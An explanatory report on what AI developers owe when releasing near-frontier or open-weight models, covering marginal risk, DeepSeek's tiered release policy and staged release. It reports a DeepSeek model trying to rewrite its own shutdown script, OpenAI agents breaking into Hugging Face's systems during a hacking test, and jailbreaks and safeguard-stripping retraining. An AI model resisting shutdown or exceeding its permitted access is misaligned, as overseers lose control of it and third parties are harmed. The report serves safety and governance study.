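# What AI developers owe when they release near-frontier models or announce artificial general intelligence

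## Releases, announcements and where a developer's duties come from

A company that builds a powerful AI model has to decide who may use it and what to say about it publicly. Both decisions affect people who had no part in them. A criminal may use the model to break into a hospital's computers, and an investor or a government may act on a claim about the model that turns out to be wrong. Legislation settles some of what the company owes these people. Its other duties depend on its promises, its contracts and ordinary moral reasons, and people disagree a good deal about them.

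### Frontier and near-frontier models

The models at issue are general-purpose, meaning one model can write software, summarise a contract, answer a medical question or operate a computer. A frontier model is among the most capable general-purpose models that exist at a given time. A near-frontier model is slightly less capable than the best. It may be a frontier developer's smaller model or the leading model of a developer close behind.

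OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September 2026 and added two smaller, cheaper models of this kind, Sol and Luna, on 22 September. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, describes Sol as meant for complex work that people do repeatedly, such as debugging code or analysing data, and Luna as meant for simpler jobs in bulk. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) that Astra reads, $2 for Sol and 10 cents for Luna. It trained the two smaller models with methods similar to Astra's, according to its *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes the next Sol as nearly matching Astra on coding, computer use and professional work, at a fifth of the price.

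DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are Chinese developers close behind the frontier. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. R1 scored close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding, and technology shares fell sharply within days of the release. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026. The company acknowledged on its Kimi blog that K3 still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but reported that it beat the other models in the comparison.

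Whether a model is "near-frontier" depends on the date and the skill in question. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* shows that Sol was the name of the company's flagship in June 2026, but by late September the company was using that name for its middle model. On 17 November, OpenAI launched its flagship GPT-6.2 Astra together with the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both received OpenAI's Critical rating for cybersecurity, but only Astra reached the High rating for AI self-improvement.

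### Hosted access, open weights and system cards

Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights, and whoever holds them can run the model. Under hosted access, the developer keeps the weights, and people use the model through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. The developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests and cut off a customer.

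Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies. Anyone with enough hardware can run the model and alter it, for instance by training it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

Moonshot offered hosted access to K3 on the day it announced the model, then published the weights on 27 July (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). Moonshot said that anyone could use the model for internal research or build it into a product, and referred readers to its licence for other uses, in a statement carried by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn as *Kimi K3开放日* ("Kimi K3 open day"). But K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so in practice only companies, universities, governments and well-funded groups can run it themselves.

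Developers usually release a new model with a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its safeguards), false statements, obedience to restrictions and dangerous capabilities. It also includes evaluations by two outside bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo Research. Nearly thirty pages deal with monitorability, which is how well a monitor can catch misbehaviour, for instance by reading the model's written reasoning. Smaller models also get system cards. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which OpenAI published on 7 October for an update of those two models, has many of the same headings. Most outsiders cannot test a model before its release, so much of what they know on the first day comes from the card.

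### Two acts, often in one event

A release changes what people can do, while an announcement changes what they believe. Either can happen alone. A company can publish test scores for a model that nobody outside the company may use, or quietly swap an improved model into an existing product.

OpenAI publicly announced GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, several weeks before its general release. At the US government's request, the company began with a limited preview. During those weeks, competitors, investors and foreign governments could revise their views of OpenAI's abilities, but only the preview group could use the model to do anything new.

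More often, a single event is both a release and an announcement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned" and reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. On the same page, OpenAI opened access to a limited set of organisations that day and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and API customers over the following days. Franzen reports that OpenAI's president also said the world was now in the "AGI era". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match or exceed people across most cognitive work, though there is no agreed definition or test.

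Releases and announcements often come together for ordinary reasons. Customers want to know why they should pay for a new model, and access lets them check the seller's claims. But the claims also affect how people use the model, since both attackers and defenders can use a published score on a hacking test to judge what is now worth trying.

It still helps to judge releases and announcements separately, because care in one does not make up for carelessness in the other. OpenAI could restrict a model to a few vetted users and still mislead the public about what it can do. Moonshot could describe K3's abilities accurately, but that would not make the weights any safer. The remedies also differ. A company can correct a false claim, but it cannot undo the decisions people have already made based on it. It can withdraw hosted access to a model, but it has no comparable remedy once it has released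 the weights.

### Four sources of duty

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A legal duty binds a developer whether or not it agrees, but only within the law's jurisdiction and only for the conduct its text covers.

**Published commitments.** OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). In the 2025 version of the framework, a Critical rating calls for safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI wrote this rule and can rewrite it, so the duty is less secure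 than one set by statute, but it is still a duty because customers, employees and officials plan around what the company has said it will do.

In October 2025, OpenAI agreed with Microsoft, one of its major investors, that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. A contractual duty like this is owed to the other party, so someone who sold shares because of a false declaration would ordinarily have no claim under the agreement.

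Four facts about a developer can give it moral duties that no statute or promise mentions: it can foresee a harm, it knows things that outsiders do not, it can prevent the harm, and it profits from the act. All four were true of OpenAI with Astra. InfoQ reports that, in expert-led tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. OpenAI therefore had evidence, before the browser's users could, of what a malicious user might do with the model. It could also choose who got the model first, and it was about to sell access.

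As a developer may point out, the hacker is the wrongdoer, and toolmakers are not normally responsible for their customers' crimes. A shop owes very little to the victim of someone who bought a kitchen knife there. But if a seller learns from its own tests that a tool opens a particular lock still in use on millions of doors, it has a reason to warn the lock's maker and wait before selling the tool, even though anyone who misuses the tool is just as guilty.

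The four facts differ in weight, and they vary with the kind of release. Profit is probably the weakest, because it does not make a model more dangerous, though it does make it fairer to ask the company to pay for precautions. Power matters a great deal, and when a developer has it depends on how people access the model. OpenAI keeps some control over a hosted model for as long as it runs the service, so its duties continue. Moonshot gave up most of its control over K3 on 27 July 2026, so it had to do most of whatever it owed the public before then.

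### Early attempts to write the norms down

Much of the detail in today's commitments and laws began as proposals for good practice. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, made one of the first systematic attempts to find out which proposals had support. For the survey reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. They rated 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The term "AGI labs" included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which said they aimed to build AGI, as well as Microsoft and Meta.

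On average, 85.2% of respondents supported each statement, and respondents disagreed in only 4.5% of all 2,285 ratings. The differences between statements are more useful than the average, especially when the statements are grouped by whether they concern access to a model or information about it.

| Proposed practice | Concerns | Mean agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | Access | 1.9 |
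| Commission outside audits of models | Access | 1.8 |
| Publish views about the risks of AGI | Information | 1.4 |
| Deploy in stages | Access | 1.3 |
| Keep weights closed unless release is demonstrably safe | Access | 1.3 |
| Avoid creating hype around AGI | Information | 1.2 |
| Notify a government before deployment | Information | 0.9 |
| Avoid models far more capable than any existing one | Access | 0.6 |
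| Notify other developers before deployment | Information | 0.4 |

Almost all survey respondents agreed that a developer should look for danger before releasing a model. Support was weaker for statements about how to release it or whom to tell. One statement said that developers should avoid hype, which GovAI's summary of the survey, *New Survey* (2023), describes as "overstating results or announcing them in attention-grabbing ways". It drew only moderate agreement, which surprised Schuett and colleagues.

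The researchers chose the survey's sample themselves, and about half of the respondents worked at the companies whose conduct was in question, which could have biased the results towards leniency. However, the company respondents agreed with the list more than the others did (1.54 on average, against 1.16 for academics and 1.36 for civil society). They agreed less with notifying governments (0.5, against 1.5 for academics), but the groups were small and that difference was not statistically significant. The vague wording of the statements is a larger problem. Respondents could easily agree that a company should adopt "appropriate" restrictions, and Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording had raised the scores. They also suspected that the release statements scored lower because they were too general, since the right way to release a model depends on the circumstances.

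The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, bases its guidance on a model's capability and type of release. It published its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* in October 2023, shortly before the first global summit on AI safety, and took public comments until January 2024. ("Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model that others build on.) On the Partnership's *Deployment Guidance* site, developers select both and receive a list of practices for that combination. The capability levels range from narrow specialist systems to the frontier, and the Partnership tells developers who are unsure where their model belongs to choose the more capable category.

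The Partnership advised developers who meant to release a frontier model openly to start with staged rollouts and restricted access, and to consider open availability only after gaining confidence in managing the risks. Boucher, a blogger who tried the combination of a frontier model and an open release when the guidance came out, took the advice as a polite way of telling developers not to release such models openly. The Partnership had no power to stop developers from doing so.

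Some of its categories are out of date. The 2024 text for frontier models with restricted access lists the ability to take actions in the world, instead of only processing information, as one mark of a frontier model. By late 2026 this ability no longer distinguishes frontier models, since OpenAI sells the mid-priced Sol for agent work and Moonshot gives away a model that can carry out long engineering projects with little supervision.

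Later commitments and codes now serve much of this purpose. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. In *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*, published that November, the Partnership urged European officials to draw on its guidance. In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice that developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. The Partnership turned to what happens after a release. It found that companies were documenting their models more consistently before launch but few people were recording the effects afterwards, a gap in both research and policymaking. Several practices from the GovAI list, including outside evaluation and published risk assessments, now appear in system cards such as Astra's. Voluntary commitments and codes cover only the companies that sign them, and neither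 DeepSeek nor Moonshot was among the sixteen in Seoul.

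## Whether a model just behind the frontier carries lighter duties

A developer close behind the frontier can point out that people who want to misuse AI can already use stronger models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that other companies may have published weights that are nearly as good. Adding a slightly weaker model would then change little, so its developer would owe the public less testing and caution than the company that first reached that level of ability.

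This argument has considerable merit and is most convincing for a hosted model that costs about as much as its rivals. It is much less convincing for weights that outperform everything else people can download, such as those Moonshot released in July 2026.

### Two worlds, with and without the release

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues gave the argument its usual form in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They judged an open release by its marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what people could already do (Zhang, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026). An analyst using their method picks one threat, such as phishing or biological weapons, and works out how much harm people could do without open models and how well existing defences cope. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse,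 asks how easily the defences could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues found that the research of the time was too thin to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse.

The marginal risk of releasing K3's weights is the expected harm if Moonshot publishes them on 27 July 2026 minus the expected harm if it withholds them and everything else stays the same.

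The world without the release does not stand still, because sooner or later someone else would publish a model as good. Call the extra expected harm per month *h*, and the number of months until an equivalent would have appeared anyway *T*. The marginal risk is then roughly *h* × *T*. If a release adds $10 million of expected damage a month and arrives three months early, it costs about $30 million. If a rival would have published the same thing a week later, it costs about $2.5 million. (The figures are invented, and the formula leaves out lasting effects, such as rivals using the published weights to build their own next models sooner.)

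Some evidence bears on *T*. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI found that the best recent open models performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. On a set of 70 narrow tests, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, most closely matched a Claude model that Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research. The gap was longer on cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to string many steps together.

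Defenders can use AISI's figure to see how long open-weight models take to match an ability that hosted models already have, but Moonshot can't use it to determine how soon another company would have published weights as good as K3's. Nobody can observe that, and a developer that wants to publish has a reason to guess that the time would have been short.

Justifying a release by what rivals will do is also somewhat circular. Suppose five developers could each publish equivalent weights in the same month. Each can truthfully claim that its own release makes almost no difference because the other four will go ahead anyway. But if all five act on this reasoning, together they cause harm that they would have prevented by all holding back. When a developer estimates the risk its release adds, it can fairly subtract the risk from models others have already released, but it has a weaker case for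 subtracting the risk from releases they might make, especially if they are waiting to see what it does.

### What a comparison with a stronger model leaves out

The result depends heavily on which existing tools count as the baseline. Zhang notes that analysts need a shared baseline and often struggle to establish one. GPT-6 Astra is far better at hacking than K3 was, but OpenAI controls who uses it, so its existence does not put its abilities within every criminal's reach. Moonshot cannot control who uses downloaded copies of K3.

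Price also affects risk, because a cheaper model allows more attempts on the same budget. OpenAI charges a fifth as much for GPT-6 Sol as for Astra. Suppose that Astra succeeded in half its attempts at some harmful task and Sol in only a fifth, with both using the same number of tokens. Five attempts with Sol would cost as much as one with Astra. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of the five succeeded would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, compared with 50% for the single attempt with Astra. Real attempts are not independent, since a model often gets stuck at the same point each time and a failed break-in may alert the victim. Still, a lower success rate per attempt does not guarantee a lower risk. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the open models AISI tested were much cheaper to run than the closed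 ones, and that AISI warned that defenders have less time to prepare.

Published weights can also become more dangerous after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to judge an open model by what a well-resourced group could get out of it with further training, rather than by its behaviour at release. Such a group can remove the safeguards and publish the altered version, which ordinary users then only have to download. The researchers, from the safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.ai, concede that the largest models need so much hardware that the risk lies mainly with well-resourced groups. That was true of K3 in July 2026, but hardware gets cheaper and the weights will still be available.

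Small permitted steps add up as well. Suppose developers treat anything up to 5% more dangerous than the best available model as a negligible change. After ten releases, each 5% more dangerous than the last, the public faces models about 63% more dangerous than at the start (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), and no developer has broken the rule. Test scores do not grow this neatly, but the problem remains whenever each release becomes the baseline for the next. One remedy is to also compare every model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model at the start of the year. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend periodically reviewing whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

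### What openness is worth

A fair comparison of the two worlds has to include the benefits of publishing weights, which are large. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims and look for biases and flaws. Some safety research, including much of the work on how models function internally, needs access to the weights. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to another company, and speakers of a language that OpenAI neglects can train one to serve them better. Open weights also give customers an alternative to a few large American firms. Tse and colleagues list all these benefits and cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that they may outweigh the added risk.

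The benefits are harder to measure. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, report that GitHub, a site where programmers share code, counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. They acknowledge that there is limited direct evidence of what advanced open-weight models contribute to the economy.

Defence is the most disputed benefit. An organisation can use an open model to search its own software for flaws, including old systems that outside experts rarely look at. But defenders have to guard every way in, because attackers need only one. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term. The balance probably differs between organisations. A bank with a security team can start using K3 within days, but a small clinic whose supplier takes six months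 to issue an update benefits much less.

A developer that counts only the marginal risk of releasing a model should also count only the marginal benefit, not the whole value of openness. If a model adds little risk because people can already download something equally good, it also adds little for researchers and defenders, unless it is cheaper or better at something they need.

Releasing the weights three months late sets researchers back three months with that model, but it also gives software suppliers time to fix the flaws the model can find. Delay hurts the commercial case for openness more than it hurts research. A developer close behind the frontier may have only a few months before its model is out of date, so a long wait could remove most of its reason to publish at all.

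### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, could become if attackers modified it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work. The researchers trained the model further to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. Then they compared it with o3, a leading closed model from OpenAI, and with other companies' open models.

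Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the closed model on a test of the hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, did about as well. The best models on the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

Even after the hostile training, gpt-oss was still less capable than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its High threshold in both areas. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capability that other open models already offered, but would not advance it substantially. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

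The design has two strengths. The researchers tested the model as strangers could retrain it after release, not just as OpenAI had prepared it. They also judged it against an absolute standard as well as against rival models. If they had relied on the comparison alone, a careless release by DeepSeek or Moonshot would have made gpt-oss look safer.

But OpenAI chose the attack methods, the tests and the threshold. The results are also closer to a lower bound on what the model can do than an upper one, because someone with better training data or a better harness (the software that supplies the model's tools and memory) might get more out of the same weights a year later. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Tse and colleagues nevertheless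 treat worst-case testing with hostile retraining as a necessary step before an open-weight release. That seems right for any developer near the frontier, since an ordinary test of the finished model leaves out retraining, the main thing that publishing the weights allows.

### What testing came with Kimi K3

Moonshot launched K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and released its weights eleven days later. In between, outsiders could test the model while Moonshot could still withhold the weights. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it and published their findings in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights came out.

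The evaluators used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working attack using each of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 still beat GLM-5.2 and set a new high for open-weight models. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

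The evaluators also gave K3 a foothold in a simulated company network and asked it to complete a 32-step attack. K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The network was deliberately vulnerable, and ten attempts are a very small sample. But if the true success rate were one in ten, seven independent attempts would have a slightly better than even chance of producing at least one success.

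Someone could cite K3's 44-point gap with US models to argue for lighter duties, or its new high for open weights to argue against them. If the question is what K3's weights let people do that earlier downloadable models did not, the comparison with GLM-5.2 is more relevant, and it suggests that K3 did add something.

Moonshot published the weights with a technical report and a custom licence. Its overview of the report, carried by Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), covers K3's architecture, training and results on nearly twenty internal test sets. The overview does not mention tests for misuse, though the full report may. The government assessment focused on hacking, so it could not settle whether K3 was safe to publish in other respects. Import AI reports that AISI planned to run its fuller comparison of K3 with closed models only after the weights were public, when a bad result could no longer have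 stopped their release.

Moonshot took more care with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. It removed material about hacking from the training data and from the practice tasks used in later training, while keeping the model's general coding skills. In ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability in New Kimi Model* (2026), the company says it aims not to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

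Tse and colleagues explain that filtering the training data is among the most durable safeguards for open-weight models, because users cannot restore a skill the model never learned. But they add that researchers do not yet know which training material produces which abilities. A model that can write and debug complex software may be capable of a good deal of hacking even if its training data included nothing about it.

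AISI tested K3.1 Pro after its weights were released. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports that the model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. No open-weight model had reached that level before. The filtering may have limited K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, but it did not make the model bad at hacking.

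Moonshot may still have kept its promise. The "absolute frontier" includes closed models, and Mythos 5 was not even Anthropic's best model. A developer could keep raising the hacking ability of the best downloadable models without breaking this promise, as long as it stayed slightly behind the strongest closed model.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek holds itself to a higher standard. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its policy on what it calls systemic risks. It remains committed to open weights, but it no longer assumes that it will make every model it hosts available to download.

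DeepSeek begins with four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. In each area, its evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a particular channel reduce the risk enough (Zhao 赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, "DeepSeek sets a 'threshold' for open source").

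Hosted access and open weights count as separate channels, and each needs its own approval. Published weights don't include the filters on DeepSeek's servers, so the company tests any model it means to publish with those filters off. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate a version of its V4-Pro model, and Concordia published its findings in November. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% of the time with them off.

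DeepSeek then places the model in a tier by comparing it with the best open-weight model and the leading closed ones. It compares them separately in each risk area because a model with unremarkable average scores may still lead in one dangerous skill.

| Tier | Level in a given risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Its standard assessment |
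| L2 | At or above the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without hosted filters, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

The analysis assesses how close the remaining risk comes to a red line, an outcome that developers treat as unacceptable. At L2, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that still work after publication. At every tier, its staff record the severity and likelihood of each harm, how unsure they are, and what the model adds by itself and cumulatively, according to Cheng (程, 2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* ("DeepSeek has just rewritten the rules: not every model can be open-source"). If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch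 to another version or remove the dangerous abilities, as Phoenix's (凤凰网) *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) ("DeepSeek publishes AI systemic risk policy") reports.

At DeepSeek, a committee of at least seven people approves L2 and L3 releases. Its members' departments include safety, legal, policy, product and operations, according to Liu (刘, 2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* ("DeepSeek's strongest models face stricter review before open release"). The committee may invite outside experts. DeepSeek has separated the teams that test models from those that release them, but its own employees still make the final decision, and some of them work on the product.

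The model card must name the risks DeepSeek assessed, summarise the results and give reasons for the release. But DeepSeek documents the safety margin at L3 internally, relies on expert judgement instead of a numerical limit, and does not promise to publish the full analysis. Outsiders will therefore be able to read that a margin exists, but may not learn how wide it is.

#### When rivals are careless

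Since DeepSeek defines its tiers by other companies' models, the tiers can shift when those companies release new ones. Suppose a rival does very little testing and releases an open-weight model that is much better at hacking than any before it. A DeepSeek model that was in L2 the day before can now be in L1, with no need for a red-line analysis or a committee vote, although the model itself hasn't changed.

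This is partly reasonable, because criminals can now download the rival's model whatever DeepSeek does. But that model may be too large for most of them to run, while DeepSeek's may be small and cheap to run. GLM-5.2 could already be such a rival model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation that found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading US models in capability but far behind on safety.

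The upper boundary moves as well. When OpenAI or Anthropic releases a stronger hosted model, a DeepSeek model that would have been in L3 may drop to L2. OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor their customers, but nobody can monitor the people who download DeepSeek's weights. A careful release by a closed developer could therefore make it easier for DeepSeek to publish a dangerous model.

DeepSeek has some protection against this. An L1 model cannot raise the best open-weight ability in any risk area, since by definition it falls short of the best. An L2 model still requires a red-line analysis, and DeepSeek promises not to release any model whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable. The protection is weakest at L1, where it depends on how seriously staff take an assessment they have already classed as standard. DeepSeek could fix this by requiring a red-line analysis of every near-frontier model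 and using the comparison with rivals only to decide how much further scrutiny to add.

### Thresholds that stay put

Tse and colleagues come closer to that approach. They sort models into zones by how much risk would remain after release, which developers judge partly by how well society could cope. Comparison with closed models mainly determines how thoroughly a developer must evaluate a model. A model that exceeds the closed frontier calls for the most intensive testing, with outside audits. A model at the frontier calls for standardised tests, and one "well below the frontier" needs only simplified evaluation and self-governance.

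In the green zone, developers can publish weights with ordinary documentation and follow-up. A model qualifies only if its risk is broadly acceptable, even in versions that other people have retrained for harm. In the yellow zone, developers should restrict or stage the release. They might give the weights to vetted researchers, approve downloads one user at a time, or offer hosted access while they continue testing. In the red zone, they suspend the release.

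The yellow zone is stricter than DeepSeek's L2. At L2, DeepSeek must consider a staged release, but once the committee approves, it may release the weights to everyone at once. Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, cites its GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Security partners tested the model first, then Z.ai widened access and opened the API, and it released the weights last.

Tse and colleagues also argue that the danger threshold should be set at a lower level of ability for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a hosted model's developer can catch some misuse. So a model slightly weaker than the best closed one may deserve more caution than the closed one if its developer plans to publish the weights.

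Two gaps weaken the framework. It doesn't define "well below the frontier" with a number, so a developer whose model is six months behind on hacking could argue for either treatment. It also leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows open weights making it worse. Concordia AI's own test of DeepSeek gives some reason to doubt that. Hosted filters reduced the attempts to rewrite a shutdown script by more than two-thirds, and those filters are lost when someone downloads the model. This result is a reason to keep loss of control on the list of risks, as DeepSeek has done, although one test in an artificial setting does not show that the model would escape control in real use.

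In a tiered proposal from July 2025, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations say a developer should open a model only if it has credible evidence that it can mitigate the risks effectively. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas the marginal-risk argument can easily leave critics having to show that a release would make things worse. The developer must meet this burden even if its rivals are careless. The proposal resembles the statement in GovAI's 2023 survey that developers should keep weights closed unless release is demonstrably safe.

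If Krueger is right about what tests can show, no developer could meet a strict version of this standard, and the world would lose the benefits of open models along with the risks. A workable version would require good evidence on a short list of severe harms, as OpenAI tried to provide for gpt-oss, and leave lesser harms to ordinary rules. It would also apply only to the most capable models. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times larger than others, and it would be unreasonable to require biological tests with hostile retraining for a model that barely counts as general-purpose.

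### Smaller models from a frontier developer

OpenAI's Sol and Luna are near-frontier models too, but OpenAI hosts them, can withdraw them, and knows a great deal about the larger model they resemble. These are good reasons for lighter duties, though not for skipping the assessment.

The October system card for Sol and Luna shows that OpenAI has assessed its smaller models in their own right. The card shares headings with Astra's, but that does not prove that the tests behind them were equally thorough. GPT-6.2 Sol's Critical rating for cybersecurity is a reason not to assume that a smaller model is safer in every area.

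The EU's code of practice tries to define when a lighter assessment is enough. A developer can do less for a model, such as not bringing in independent outside evaluators, if the model resembles one that has already gone through a full assessment and does no better on relevant tests. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, included a section on "similarly safe or safer models" in its template for safety frameworks, which is based largely on the code. The code's comparison is better than DeepSeek's in one respect, because the reference model must have passed an assessment, so a developer cannot use a rival's careless release as the basis for comparison.

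It still leaves out price, as do legal thresholds based on computing power or revenue. OpenAI charges a hundredth as much for Luna as for Astra, so the price of one attempt with Astra could buy a hundred with Luna. If Luna scores lower than Astra on every dangerous task, OpenAI can reasonably skip some of the repeat testing, provided it also checks what Luna achieves in a hundred attempts.

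## How staged release works and where it fails

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model can release the model in stages, rather than selling it to everyone at once or withholding it. The developer gives access to successively wider groups and decides before each step whether to proceed. It can learn from mistakes while few people have the model, and if the danger is hacking, the owners of vulnerable software get time to fix it.

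### GPT-2 and the years without staging

OpenAI made staged release famous in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible fake news, and withheld the full version. It released successively larger versions from May and published the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that by then the harms OpenAI feared had not appeared and alternatives were available. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that the staging had helped much, because other people could easily reproduce the work, but thought it might set a precedent.

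Defenders also could do little in those nine months to prepare for GPT-2, because no update can protect readers from convincing fake text the way a patch repairs a software flaw.

For the next seven years, developers mostly tested a model, trained it to refuse dangerous requests and then released it to everyone. Hosted access made this easier, but the approach only works if the safeguards are strong enough for the model's abilities. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its safeguards were not strong enough.

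### What should permit each step

**Internal testing** should come before wide use inside the company, because a model can do damage without ever going on sale. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It now also requires a model like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff use it, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains. (Alignment here means that the model does what its developers and users intend and stays within the limits they set.)

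A public warning needs less evidence than any other step. A developer should give one as soon as it can't rule out that a model has a dangerous ability, because waiting for proof leaves defenders less time to prepare. The developer can state the kind of danger and its likely timing without describing any unrepaired flaw.

Outside evaluators should test both the model and its safeguards, and report their findings before the developer commits to a launch date. Otherwise a bad result arrives when customers and investors already expect the product.

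A developer granting **trusted access** should have evidence about the users as well as the model. Users should have something important to protect, be able to keep their accounts secure, and have staff who can fix the flaws they find. Vetting users does little to protect against a model that misbehaves, because an agent that exceeds its instructions can harm a well-meaning hospital as well as a careless one.

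Developers should not open a model to general access until its safeguards have withstood determined attacks by testers who know how those safeguards work. Testers look especially for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. Failing to find one after several weeks of testing is much better evidence that the safeguards work than the weak evidence from a single afternoon.

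Withdrawal works best if the developer has decided beforehand what would trigger it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring each jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that scores high on all four could justify closing access the same day, while a low score calls for a repair with the service still running.

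### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

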